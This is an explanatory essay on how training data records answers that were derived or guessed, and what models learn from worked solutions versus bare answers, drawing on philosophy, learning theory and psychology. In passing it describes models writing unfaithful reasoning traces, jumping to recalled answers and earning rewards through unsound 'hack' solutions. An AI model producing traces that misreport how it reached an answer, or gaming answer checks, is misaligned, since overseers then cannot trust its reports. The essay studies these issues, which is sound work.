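# Telling reasoned answers from guessed ones in written training data

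## What it means to derive or guess an answer, and what a text records

Large language models learn by predicting text, and much of their training text consists of questions with answers. People wrote some of it, in textbooks, forums and exam keys, and models wrote some, which developers filter before using. Often the answer comes with working, and the two together make a worked solution. Readers tend to assume the working shows how the writer got the answer, and developers tend to hope that a model trained on it will learn to get answers the same way. Even when the answer is right, the writer may have reached it differently, and the model may not learn the method shown.

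An example problem is to find the last digit of 7 to the power 2026. The answer is 9, and the following four texts all end with it.

- (A) 9.
- (B) The first four powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1. The last digit of each power depends only on the last digit of the one before, and 1 times 7 gives 7 again, so these four digits repeat for ever. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves remainder 2. The answer is the second digit in the cycle, 9.
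- (C) 7 to the power 6 is 117,649, which ends in 9. Exponents that end in 6 all behave like 6. Since 2026 ends in 6, the answer is 9.
- (D) The same words as B, in the same order. Its writer first looked up the answer in the back of the book.

An answer is derived if its author reached it through steps that establish it. The answer in text B is derived if its writer worked down the page line by line. An answer is guessed if its author picked it by plausibility, recall or chance, without going through such steps. The answer in text A could be either. The writer of D had already fixed his answer when he produced steps to justify it, which is called post-hoc rationalisation.

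### What a reader can check

Texts B and C differ in soundness, meaning whether the written steps, taken as an argument, establish the answer. The steps in B do, but the middle sentence of C is false, because 16 also ends in 6 and 7 to the power 16 ends in 1. The rule happens to work whenever the tens digit of the exponent is even, as in 2026. A reader can find the error with some arithmetic, without knowing anything about the writer.

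Texts B and D differ in provenance, meaning how the writer actually got to 9. A teacher, a second model or a checking program that has only the text can in principle tell B from C, but not B from D, because B and D have the same words. Any verdict on B therefore also applies to D.

In practice, automatic checks can miss many flawed steps. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a study in which domain experts marked the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers, and the benchmark's automatic checks caught only 36% of those steps. Better checkers could raise that figure, but no checker of texts will tell B from D, because the evidence that separates them lies outside the text, in a draft, a browser history, or a second exam in a room without the book. It would also help to know how often students who hand in exactly these words copied from the key. If nine in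 ten did, this one probably did too, but that inference depends on knowing the rate. People who already have the answer may also tend to write differently from people who don't. Wording would then give some evidence about provenance across many texts, but it still couldn't distinguish two identical ones.

### What it takes to have used the steps

Philosophers discuss this gap in terms of the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives the example of two jurors who paid attention throughout the same trial and have the same good evidence that the defendant is guilty. One believes it because of the evidence, the other because the man looks suspicious.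 Both are right, but only the first knows that he is guilty. If asked for reasons, both could recite the same evidence, which would be text B from one juror and text D from the other.

Another of Turri's cases bears more directly on learning. Two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win, one by modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q) and the other by a rule that allows any conclusion from any two premises. Their arguments are identical on paper, and each man did use the premises he cites. So even a candid writer leaves out the rule that took him from one line to the next, and that rule determines what he will conclude from other premises.

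It is not always clear whether someone used a good argument. The encyclopedia describes a case of Keith Lehrer's in which a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated but correct proof of innocence and understands it, but still believes in his client's innocence only because of the cards. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could know his client was innocent; Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. The writer of D may be in the lawyer's position, if he looked up the 9 and then followed the cycle with full understanding. It helps to ask whether he would have reported 1 if the remainder had come out as 0, or would have changed the working until it gave 9. Kevin McCain's account of basing, which the encyclopedia also describes, uses a similar test, in which, roughly, a reason is a cause of a belief if changing the reason would change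 the belief. On that view, the writer did use his steps if he would have reported 1.

The same test works for language models, because researchers can change a line of a model's trace (the text it writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought) and run the model again. The usual terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide faithfulness into several conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would disturb the answer. The answer must depend on the steps and not on something else, such as a hint in the prompt, and the steps must include every critical cause. Barez and colleagues also list soundness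 but relax that condition, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Text C could be faithful in this way if its writer believed the rule about exponents ending in 6.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides two terms for the contrast between B and D. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. The steps in D are sufficient, but they were not necessary if the writer would have reported 9 regardless.

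A model has no notebook apart from its trace, so one might object to comparing it with the writer of D. Each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes becomes input for the next round of computation, and the model could use the tokens to recompute anything else that carries over. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) accept this in *State over Tokens* but deny that it makes the trace an explanation. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, by appending each new value to a list: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs every earlier number to get to 42, but nobody could infer from the list how it computed any of them. A different program might compute two numbers per round and print only the second. Another might add 10 to every number it prints and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Similarly, a model can need its trace to reach an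 answer even though the trace doesn't show how it computed each line.

### Degrees of guessing

An answer can be partly derived and partly guessed. Someone who guesses the last digit of 7 to the power 2026 by picking at random from the ten digits is right one time in ten. A power of 7 is odd and never a multiple of 5, so it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a random pick from those four is right one time in four. An even power of 7 is also a power of 49, which always ends in 9 or 1, so the chance rises to one in two. These eliminations are sound, but they don't solve the problem. They raise the guess rate, which is the probability that an unsound attempt still ends in the right answer, from 0.1 to 0.5. One more elimination turns the guess into a derivation, because the exponent of 49 is 1013 and odd powers of 49 end in 9.

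Recall is a different sort of guess, because it can be almost perfectly reliable on problems the writer has seen before and worthless on others. It can also be hidden in written working. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "miracle step" when a muddled solution jumps to the correct expression without justification. Mang, Chen and colleagues suspect that models often remember the answer at that point. Their list of unsound routes to right answers also includes some similar to text C, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two 6s.

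In pattern extrapolation, the writer computes a few cases and declares that the pattern continues. Text B comes close to this. Without its sentence on why the four digits must repeat, it would only make a correct observation about four powers of 7 and assume that the pattern holds for the 2026th.

Guess-and-check justifies an answer only when the check rules out the alternatives. If a writer proposes 9 as the last digit of an even power of 7 and confirms only that such a power can end in 9, the check does not establish the answer, because the power could also end in 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) treats trying out candidate roots as legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, and as a "hack" where the writer never rules out the competitors. It also requires a solution to exercise the skill the problem was meant to test, which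 a sound solution may not do. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes from their product, a 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers, and multiplies candidates until a product matches. The paper counts this as a hack, but a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. By the definitions used here, the model derived the answer by brute force. The paper's headline frequencies, from 2.2% of solutions on common problems to 37.4% on a very hard benchmark, therefore cover slightly more than unsound reasoning.

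### How training uses such texts

The simplest way to train on worked solutions is supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model a question q and a target text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

L = −[log p(t₁ | q) + log p(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. For text A the sum has one term. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. For text C the sum runs over the false rule too, and training makes that sentence more probable along with the rest, because nothing in the formula stands for truth.

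B and D contain the same tokens, so they produce the same loss and the same weight updates, and a model learns the same thing from them whatever their provenance. Provenance does affect which texts get written. Someone with the answer key can write working for problems he could not have solved, and his answer will be right even if the working is bad. Developers have produced such texts on purpose. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has a model attempt a set of problems and keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct. When the model fails a problem, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. Zelikman and colleagues then delete the hint and fine-tune the model on the rationale as though the model had needed no hint.

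Other methods depend on feedback about an attempt. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so all four texts would get full marks. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people point to the first major mistake in each solution, which in text C would be the sentence about exponents ending in 6. Uesato and colleagues also class fine-tuning on complete written solutions as process-based, since the steps are part of the target. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Step labels separate B from C but not from D, and they cost far more than an answer key.

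Because labels are scarce, developers train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, so text C counts as a success in its training data. A process reward model learns to score each step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. With made-up numbers, three steps scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give 0.90. If the middle score drops to 0.10, as it should for the false rule, the product falls to about 0.10.

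In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, a program takes the place of a reward model. The model samples solutions to a problem, and the program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference. A match receives a fixed reward, 10 in the *Tulu 3* runs, and anything else receives 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the model samples both text B and text C, each receives 10.

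### What carries over to the next problem

Suppose the next question is to find the last digit of 7 to the power 2016. The method in text B gives remainder 0 and the correct digit, 1. The rule in text C gives 9 again, which is wrong. A model that had learned this rule would be right for half of all exponents ending in 6, and a developer who checked only final answers would keep rewarding it in those cases.

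A text's soundness and provenance don't determine what a learner acquires from it. A model could train on text B, which is sound, and learn the habit of answering 9 whenever the remainder is 2. This habit gives the right answer for 7 to the power 2026 and 3 to the power 2026, but not for 2 to the power 2026, which ends in 4. Like the two men with their premises about the Spurs, a model that learned the cycle and a model that learned the habit can write the same solution to the first problem.

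The harm from training on lucky solutions depends on how easily the answer can be guessed. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) makes this point about STaR, which assumes that a rationale is probably correct if its answer is correct. This holds in arithmetic, where a mistake rarely produces the right number. It fails in most logical reasoning tasks, where right answers often come with bad rationales, and a model fine-tuned on those rationales learns reasoning that generalises poorly.

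## What theory says a learner can recover from answers and from written steps

### Inference from the answer alone

A developer who has an answer key but can't check steps can still estimate how often a right answer came from a sound attempt. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 300 of them follow a sound method. Of those 300, 270 end in the right answer and 30 miss it through a late slip, such as a miscopied digit. The other 700 attempts are unsound, but at a guess rate of 20%, 140 of them also end in the right answer. Keeping only the right answers leaves 410 solutions, of which 270, or 66%, are sound. At a guess rate of 1%, only 7 unsound attempts end in the right answer, and 97% of the kept solutions are sound.

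By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds that the attempt was sound by 0.9/g, where 0.9 is the success rate of sound attempts and g is the guess rate, the chance that a guess is right. The odds here start at 3 to 7. A guess rate of 20% multiplies them by 4.5, and a rate of 1% multiplies them by 90. The result also depends on the starting odds, which are lower for hard problems because fewer attempts at them are sound. The last two columns below give the probability that a right answer came from a sound attempt.

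| Answer format | Guess rate | If 30% of attempts are sound | If 5% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 44% | 9% |
| Four options | 25% | 61% | 16% |
| One digit out of ten | 10% | 79% | 32% |
| One of a hundred plausible numbers | 1% | 97% | 83% |

How useful an answer key is depends heavily on the format of the answers. On a true-or-false question that few attempts solve by sound reasoning, more than nine in ten correct answers are right by luck.

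The guess rate depends on how attempts go wrong as well as on how many answers are possible, so longer answers protect against blind guessing but not always against bad methods. Suppose the question about 7 to the power 2026 had asked for the last three digits, which are 649. A blind guess would succeed one time in a thousand. The false rule in text C, that exponents ending in 6 all behave like 6, would still give the right answer, because 7 to the power 6 is 117,649. The rule would be right just as often for the last three digits as for the last digit alone.

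Recall can even raise the guess rate above the success rate of sound work. If the problems have leaked and unsound attempts retrieve the stored answer 95% of the time, a right answer has a 29% chance of having come from a sound attempt. That is slightly below the 30% the developer started with, so checking the answers has not helped.

A second question of the same kind helps if lucky guesses on the two questions are independent. At a guess rate of 20%, two right answers from the same method raise the probability that the method is sound from 30% to 90%. But a writer who believes the rule in text C will be right about the exponents 2026, 2046 and 2066 for the same bad reason, and only an exponent with an odd tens digit will reveal the error.

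### Imitating a writer who knows more

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write what the writer wrote, without any estimate of this kind. The writer may have known or worked out things that the model can't. Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that this leads to overconfidence. (Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning.) An expert who knows a fact seldom stops to ask about it, so a model trained on the expert's texts will seldom ask either, even when it doesn't know the fact.

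Let x be the question, a the next piece of text, and k whatever the expert knows and the model doesn't. The best prediction available to the model is an average over the possible values of k:

P(a | x) = Σ P(a | x, k) · P(k | x).

Drawing a from this average gives the same result as drawing a value of k according to its probability, then writing what an expert who had seen that value would write. In effect, the model guesses the missing fact and continues as if it had looked it up, and the output doesn't show where it guessed.

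The model may also lack the ability to do a computation that the human can do. Gao imagines a setting where the model and the human demonstrator have exactly the same information, and using a calculator carries a small penalty. If the human is good at mental arithmetic and the model is bad at it, the model will still use the calculator only as often as the human did.

The last-digit problem shows the same effect. Suppose a learner trains on bare answers like text A, for powers of 7 with evenly spread exponents, but cannot reduce an exponent modulo 4 (find the remainder after dividing it by 4). It can still learn that the answers 7, 9, 3 and 1 are equally common, and it minimises its average loss by giving each a probability of 1/4. That loss is ln 4, or 1.39. Giving 0.7 to the 9 and 0.1 to each of the others would raise the loss to −¼(ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.1), or 1.82. The equal probabilities are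 perfectly calibrated, but the learner has to answer with one digit. Its training texts state every answer without hedging, because their writers knew the answer, so the learner also states its digit without hedging and is wrong three times in four.

A model that writes several lines can also treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the recorded data contains the prize. A model trained on these records doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens each box half the time. Whichever box it opens, it then predicts the prize with certainty, as the data taught it to, although the correct probability is 1/2.

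Ortega and colleagues argue that the mistake is to condition on the model's own action as though the expert had chosen it. Only the expert's choice gives evidence about where the prize is. They propose treating the model's actions as interventions, which may change what happens next but give no evidence about what was already the case. In their simulation of a five-armed slot machine, imitators that conditioned on their own past choices tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong arm. Imitators that treated their past choices as interventions explored more and found the best arm.

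Something similar could happen within a worked solution. The sentence in text B about the remainder is good evidence about 2026 if a person did the division, but if a model guessed the remainder, the sentence is only as reliable as the guess. The model still writes the rest of the solution just as confidently. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the visible text largely determines what the expert knew. The exponent determines its remainder, so here only a learner that cannot do the division lacks the information.

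A learner that can learn the rule lowers its loss by doing so. If it learns to use whether the exponent is odd or even, two candidates remain and the loss falls from ln 4 to ln 2, or about 0.69. If it also learns which remainder belongs to each possible pair of final digits, the loss falls to 0. Because partial progress also lowers the loss, training pushes the learner towards the rule. For missing computations, the imitation argument therefore applies only to learners that are too weak or have not trained for long enough.

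The reply doesn't help when the writer had an answer key, a browser or a conversation with a colleague that the model never sees. It is also incomplete for computations, because a learner with enough memory can store which exponent goes with which digit and lower its training loss as much as it would by learning the computation.

Gao adds that reinforcement learning favours calibration because an overconfident agent earns less reward, but this depends on how the reward is defined. In the Tulu 3 runs, a matching answer earns 10 and anything else earns 0, so a guess with a one-in-four chance of matching earns 2.5 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0.

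### What written steps add

Suppose the same learner trains on solutions like text B. It still can't divide by 4, so at the sentence about the remainder it spreads its probability evenly over 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a loss of ln 4. The last digit then follows from the list of four and adds almost nothing, so the total loss is the same as with bare answers. When this learner writes its own solutions, the remainder will be wrong three times in four, followed by a correct reading of the cycle. The steps have narrowed down which ability is missing, but they haven't supplied it. A text that broke the division down further (hundreds don't matter because 4 divides 100, and 26 is 6 times 4 plus 2) might make that ability learnable.

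Steps can also help a learner to choose between rules that give similar answers. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much. In their setting, a hypothesis is a rule h that takes a question and returns both steps and an answer. The learner has a class H of such rules, one of which, h*, produced all the training data. It trains on steps and answers, but at test time only wrong answers count against it. The chain-of-thought information at error level ε is

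I(ε) = the minimum of −ln P(h and h* give the same steps and the same answer),

where the minimum is over all the rules in H whose answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of questions. A large value means that every rule with too many wrong answers soon betrays itself in its steps or its answers.

For a finite class, any rule that fits all the training examples will have an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

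m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

In the proof, a bad rule that matches h* on a share p of questions fits all m examples with probability p^m, which is at most e^(−m·I(ε)). With m as above, this is at most δ/|H| for each bad rule, so the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most δ.

Suppose there are a million rules, ε is 5% and δ is 1%, so the numerator is 18.4. With answers alone, the worst rival may agree with h* on just under 95% of questions. The denominator is then −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and the learner needs about 360 examples. If every such rival also gives different steps on at least half of all questions, I(ε) is at least ln 2, or 0.69, and 27 worked solutions are enough.

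Altabaa and colleagues show that I(ε) is never below ε, so steps can't make learning harder as long as one rule in the class produces both the steps and the answers. They also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability that some rule with an error of at least ε fits the whole sample is at least δ. In simulations with small automata, where the steps were the states the machine passed through, the number of examples needed was close to the theory's predictions.

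Text C's rule is easy to eliminate. On exponents ending in 6, it gives the same answer as text B's method half the time, so a single answer eliminates it with probability 1/2. Its steps never match text B's, so one worked solution is enough to eliminate it. The habit of answering 9 whenever the remainder is 2 is harder to detect. If all the training questions are about powers of 7, the habit matches text B in every step and every answer, so no number of examples will reveal it. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees few errors only on questions drawn from the same source as the training questions, not on questions about powers of 2.

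Altabaa and colleagues show that the steps add no information when the steps and the answer come from unrelated rules. At the other extreme, the steps in a single example reveal the whole rule, so one example is enough to learn it.

Learning can go worse when no rule in the class fits the data. Altabaa and colleagues consider data in which some rule gets every answer right but every rule gets every set of steps wrong. A learner that tries to match both steps and answers can't tell the rules apart, because they all fail on every example. A learner that ignored the steps and trained only on the answers would avoid this problem.

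### How much a learner loses without the steps

Altabaa and colleagues treat the steps as an extra label, but language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study this case in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, using a model that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A fixed but unknown function f takes a string and returns the next token, 0 or 1. Applying f to a question T times gives a chain of T tokens, and the last one is the answer. One learner sees whole chains and another sees only the answers, and both must predict the answers to new questions.

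The learner that sees the chains needs at most

(c/ε) · (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

examples, where c depends on the class of functions but not on T. (The class must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings its functions can produce.) A thousand-step solution therefore needs no more examples than a ten-step one. This makes sense because each token in the chain is itself an example of what f does with the text before it.

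Joshi and colleagues proved that when a learner sees only answers, the number it needs grows at most in proportion to the chain length T. Hanneke and colleagues later showed that almost any growth rate from constant to proportional occurs for some class of functions. For some classes the learner hardly needs to see the steps, while for others doubling the chain length doubles the number of answers needed.

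Real models sample their tokens at random, so even a complete chain shows only one draw from each distribution along the way. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, bound the cost of losing the steps in that setting. They measure error by how much the learner's loss on the final token exceeds the lowest possible loss. For chains of M tokens and a fixed level of confidence, they prove that

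m_answers(ε) ≤ C · (M/ε) · (1 + m_steps(cε)),

where m_answers and m_steps are the numbers of examples needed with answers alone and with full chains, and C and c are constants that don't depend on the class. For chains of 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the factor M/ε is 10,000. They also construct classes where the loss of the steps really does cost this much, up to a constant.

The bound compares the answer-only learner with a step-trained learner held to a somewhat stricter accuracy, cε instead of ε. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that no general bound exists if both learners must reach the same accuracy, because they can construct classes where the ratio is arbitrarily large. Those classes depend on the accuracy demanded, so they are worst cases and don't describe typical problems.

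In one example that is closer to a language model, the probability of each token depends on a weighted sum of the last d tokens, and the chain has d² tokens. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning requires about d/ε examples with full chains and about d²/ε with answers alone. With d = 100, that is about 100 times fewer examples with full chains. An efficient algorithm can also learn these rules from full chains, but none can learn them from answers alone if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of a noisy parity problem holds. That problem is to predict whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones, given examples of which some are mislabelled. So the answers may contain enough information to learn the rules even when no learner could do so in a realistic amount of time.

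### Whether the recorded steps produce the answer

All three papers assume that the steps are how the answer arose. In Altabaa and colleagues' main theorem, one rule in the learner's class returns both the steps and the answer. In the other two papers, the last token comes from applying the same generator to the question and the earlier tokens. The learner can trust the steps because of this assumption, which may not hold for a written solution.

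The theorems assume only that a suitable rule exists, regardless of how the writer reached the answer. If the writer of text D always looked up the answer and then wrote exactly what the writer of text B would have written, the rule behind text B would fit all his texts too. A learner could therefore recover the method from post-hoc rationalisations, even if their writers never used that method to find an answer.

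Problems arise when knowing the answer changes the written steps. If a muddled solution jumps to the correct expression at the crucial line, no simple rule produces that line, and a generator of such solutions would have to contain the answer key. If the learner's class has no such generator, the steps can mislead the learner. If the class does have one, because the model can memorise, the learner may fit the data by storing answers, which doesn't help with new problems. Rationales that a model writes with the answer as a hint, as in STaR, may or may not have this problem, depending on whether the model uses the hint to find the proper steps or distorts the steps to reach the answer.

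Polished solutions fit the assumption badly in another way. Hanneke and colleagues compare a mathematics student who sees only a master's statements and polished proofs with one who also sees the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches. They liken the first student's position to training on answers alone. Most worked textbook solutions are polished in this way. Every line may be sound and the last may follow from the others, but the text doesn't show how the writer chose the first.

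### Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps

A learner may also receive feedback on solutions of varying quality, either on each step (process supervision) or only on the final answer (outcome supervision). Developers have paid for step labels on the assumption that a learner gains more from process supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference is small in one respect.

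They model a solution as a sequence of H steps. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action, and the pair earns a reward between 0 and 1. Under process supervision the data contain every step's reward, and under outcome supervision only their sum. The learner's goal in both cases is a policy, a way of choosing actions, with a high expected total reward. With only totals to go on, Jia and colleagues look for the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares, and then use these estimates as if they were real step labels. They prove that, up to a constant,

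|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n).

Here J(π) is the true expected total for a policy π, Ĵ(π) is the estimate from the fitted rewards, n is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all combinations of state and action, of how often π reaches a combination to how often the data do. Algorithms that learn from step rewards also need a number of solutions that grows with C. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. If outcome-trained systems do worse in practice, Jia and colleagues suspect that the algorithms are the cause.

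The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel. An estimate that is too high by 0.5 at one step and too low by 0.5 at the next still gets the total right. The proof uses the fact that what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the solution reached it. Any commonly visited state therefore connects many different beginnings to many different endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied much, the errors in the endings couldn't cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong.

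This argument depends on different solutions passing through the same states. Suppose a solution has ten steps with two options each, and the choices in the data are random. If the state is only the step number, a policy that always takes the first option has C = 2, because the data take that option half the time at every step. If the state is the whole history, C is 1,024, because only one random solution in 1,024 has that history. Language models are usually in the second case, because their state is the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level preference training, where coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, since both guarantees depend on C, but neither guarantee is very useful when C is huge.

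Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that outcome labels, which give only the total reward, require on the order of H⁴/ε² solutions when coverage is good. The known lower bound for step labels is of order H³/ε², which suggests that outcome labels need about 20 times as much data for 20-step solutions. Their hard case has two actions per step and no uncertainty about the transitions, so the extra data is needed only because the H rewards are added into one number.

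A learner can need far more solutions when the outcome is not a sum. A proof is sound only if every step is sound, so its score is naturally a product, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 if any step fails. Ren and Xie show that learning from such all-or-nothing outcomes can require on the order of 2^H solutions, even with C no greater than 2. For example, someone who tries random settings on a lock with 20 two-way switches, and learns only whether it opened, will succeed about once in a million tries. If they also learn which switches were right, they know the combination after one try. A trained model doesn't start from random guesses. If it gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, it gets all of them right about 12% of the time, which is often enough to learn from.

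A similar split appears when the learner collects its own data as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards under a coverage condition. It also constructs a case without that condition in which outcome rewards need exponentially more attempts than step rewards.

None of this shows that outcome feedback leads to sound steps. Jia and colleagues' theorem requires the outcome to be a sum of step rewards. An answer check meets this requirement if every step reward is 0 except the last, which is 1 if the answer matches. But these rewards don't measure soundness, so text C earns as much as text B. The theorem addresses how much data a learner needs to maximise any given reward. A developer who wants sound steps but rewards right answers will often reward unsound steps when the guess rate is high.

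### Shortest solutions and dead ends

Even a set of sound solutions can leave out something the learner needs. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove this for backtracking, the ability to give up on a failed approach and return to an earlier choice.

They model a reasoning problem as a map. The path from the start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch passes through K links in a row and ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. Each link consists of L parallel edges between the same two points, and any of those edges will do. The learner is a table of probabilities for the next move given the last one. After pretraining, it picks at random among the possible moves.

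Wei and Kim first fine-tune this learner on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. After a forward move, the probability of another forward move rises to nearly 1. The training paths contain no backward moves, so fine-tuning does not change the pretrained probabilities of what to do after a backward move. On a wrong branch, the learner runs to the leaf and has to turn back. After each backward move, it continues towards the fork with a probability of only 1/(L + 1). Otherwise it turns forward again and returns to the same leaf. Wei and Kim show that the expected time to find the target grows as W·L^K.

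With RLVR, the learner makes its own attempts and earns a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each move. Wandering for long at the end of a wrong branch adds many penalties, so the probability of continuing backward after a backward move also rises to nearly 1. The expected time then grows only as W·K. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 links and 5 edges per link, the time settled at 900 moves. The formula for the learner trained on shortest paths gives on the order of 15 × 5¹⁵, or about 460 billion moves.

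The imitation argument explains part of this failure. The expert who drew the shortest path to a leaf knew which branch led there. The learner in this set-up can't use the target to choose its moves, so it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end as directly as the expert did. It usually then needs to turn back, which the expert never had to do.

Supervised fine-tuning does not itself cause the slowdown, because when Wei and Kim fine-tune the original learner on the paths that the RLVR-trained learner takes, including dead ends, the expected time again grows only as W·K. An outside program that stops the learner trained on shortest paths from making the same move twice can also reduce the slowdown. That learner's time then falls to the order of W·K·L, which in the simulated case is about five times that of the RLVR-trained learner.

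The size of the gap depends on how limited this learner is. It remembers only its last move and ignores the target, whereas a language model can use the question and everything it has written so far. Because the question includes the target, a language model might learn from shortest paths which branch to take and need to backtrack less often. It may also have learned how to abandon a failed attempt from examples in its pretraining data. The proof still shows that, for any learner, if the solutions never include backtracking, the loss on them gives no direct incentive to learn it.

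## What people's written explanations reveal about how they reached an answer

The theorems about learning from steps assume that the steps produced the answer. Psychologists can test this assumption for human authors by introducing a cause of someone's judgement, asking the person to explain the judgement, and checking whether the person mentions the cause.

### Explaining a judgement afterwards

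Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that when people explain their own judgements, they mostly name a cause that seems plausible, as they would for someone else's judgement, instead of looking back at how they reached their own.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, reported that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each of these five details had influenced each rating. Because the combination of details differed between readers, the experimenters could calculate each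 detail's actual average effect and compare it with the estimates.

For intelligence, the estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. A second group never saw the file and only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew that person was attractive. Their estimates closely matched the readers', with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, and were also accurate only for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable, and that these beliefs happen to be correct for intelligence.

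Each correlation covers only five details, so the values are rough. The comparison with outsiders is the more useful part of the design. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as awareness of one's own thinking only if it is more accurate than an outsider's prediction. Few worked solutions would pass this test. Text B contains nothing that only its writer could have known, since anyone who knows about cycles of last digits can write it.

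Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people can never report accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) goes further. It calls their review of earlier research selective and their comparison of subjects' explanations with outsiders' guesses confounded, and argues that demand characteristics (cues about what the experimenter expects) undermine their data. Agreement with outsiders is ambiguous, because someone who remembers the real cause will also agree with an outsider who guesses it.

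The experiment closest to problem solving in Nisbett and Wilson's review is one that Norman Maier published in 1931. He asked people to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked past. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, and he then asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees across a river. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also twirled a weight on a cord in front of some people before giving the real hint. The twirling didn't help anyone solve the problem, but everyone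 who saw it credited it with the solution and denied that the real hint had played any part.

### Speaking during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and on when and how the experimenter asks. In their model, whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, where they can report it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head by first working out 7 × 45 can report the intermediate product, 315, while someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls the 7 directly and has no intermediate result to report. With enough practice, longer calculations also stop leaving intermediate results that a person can report.

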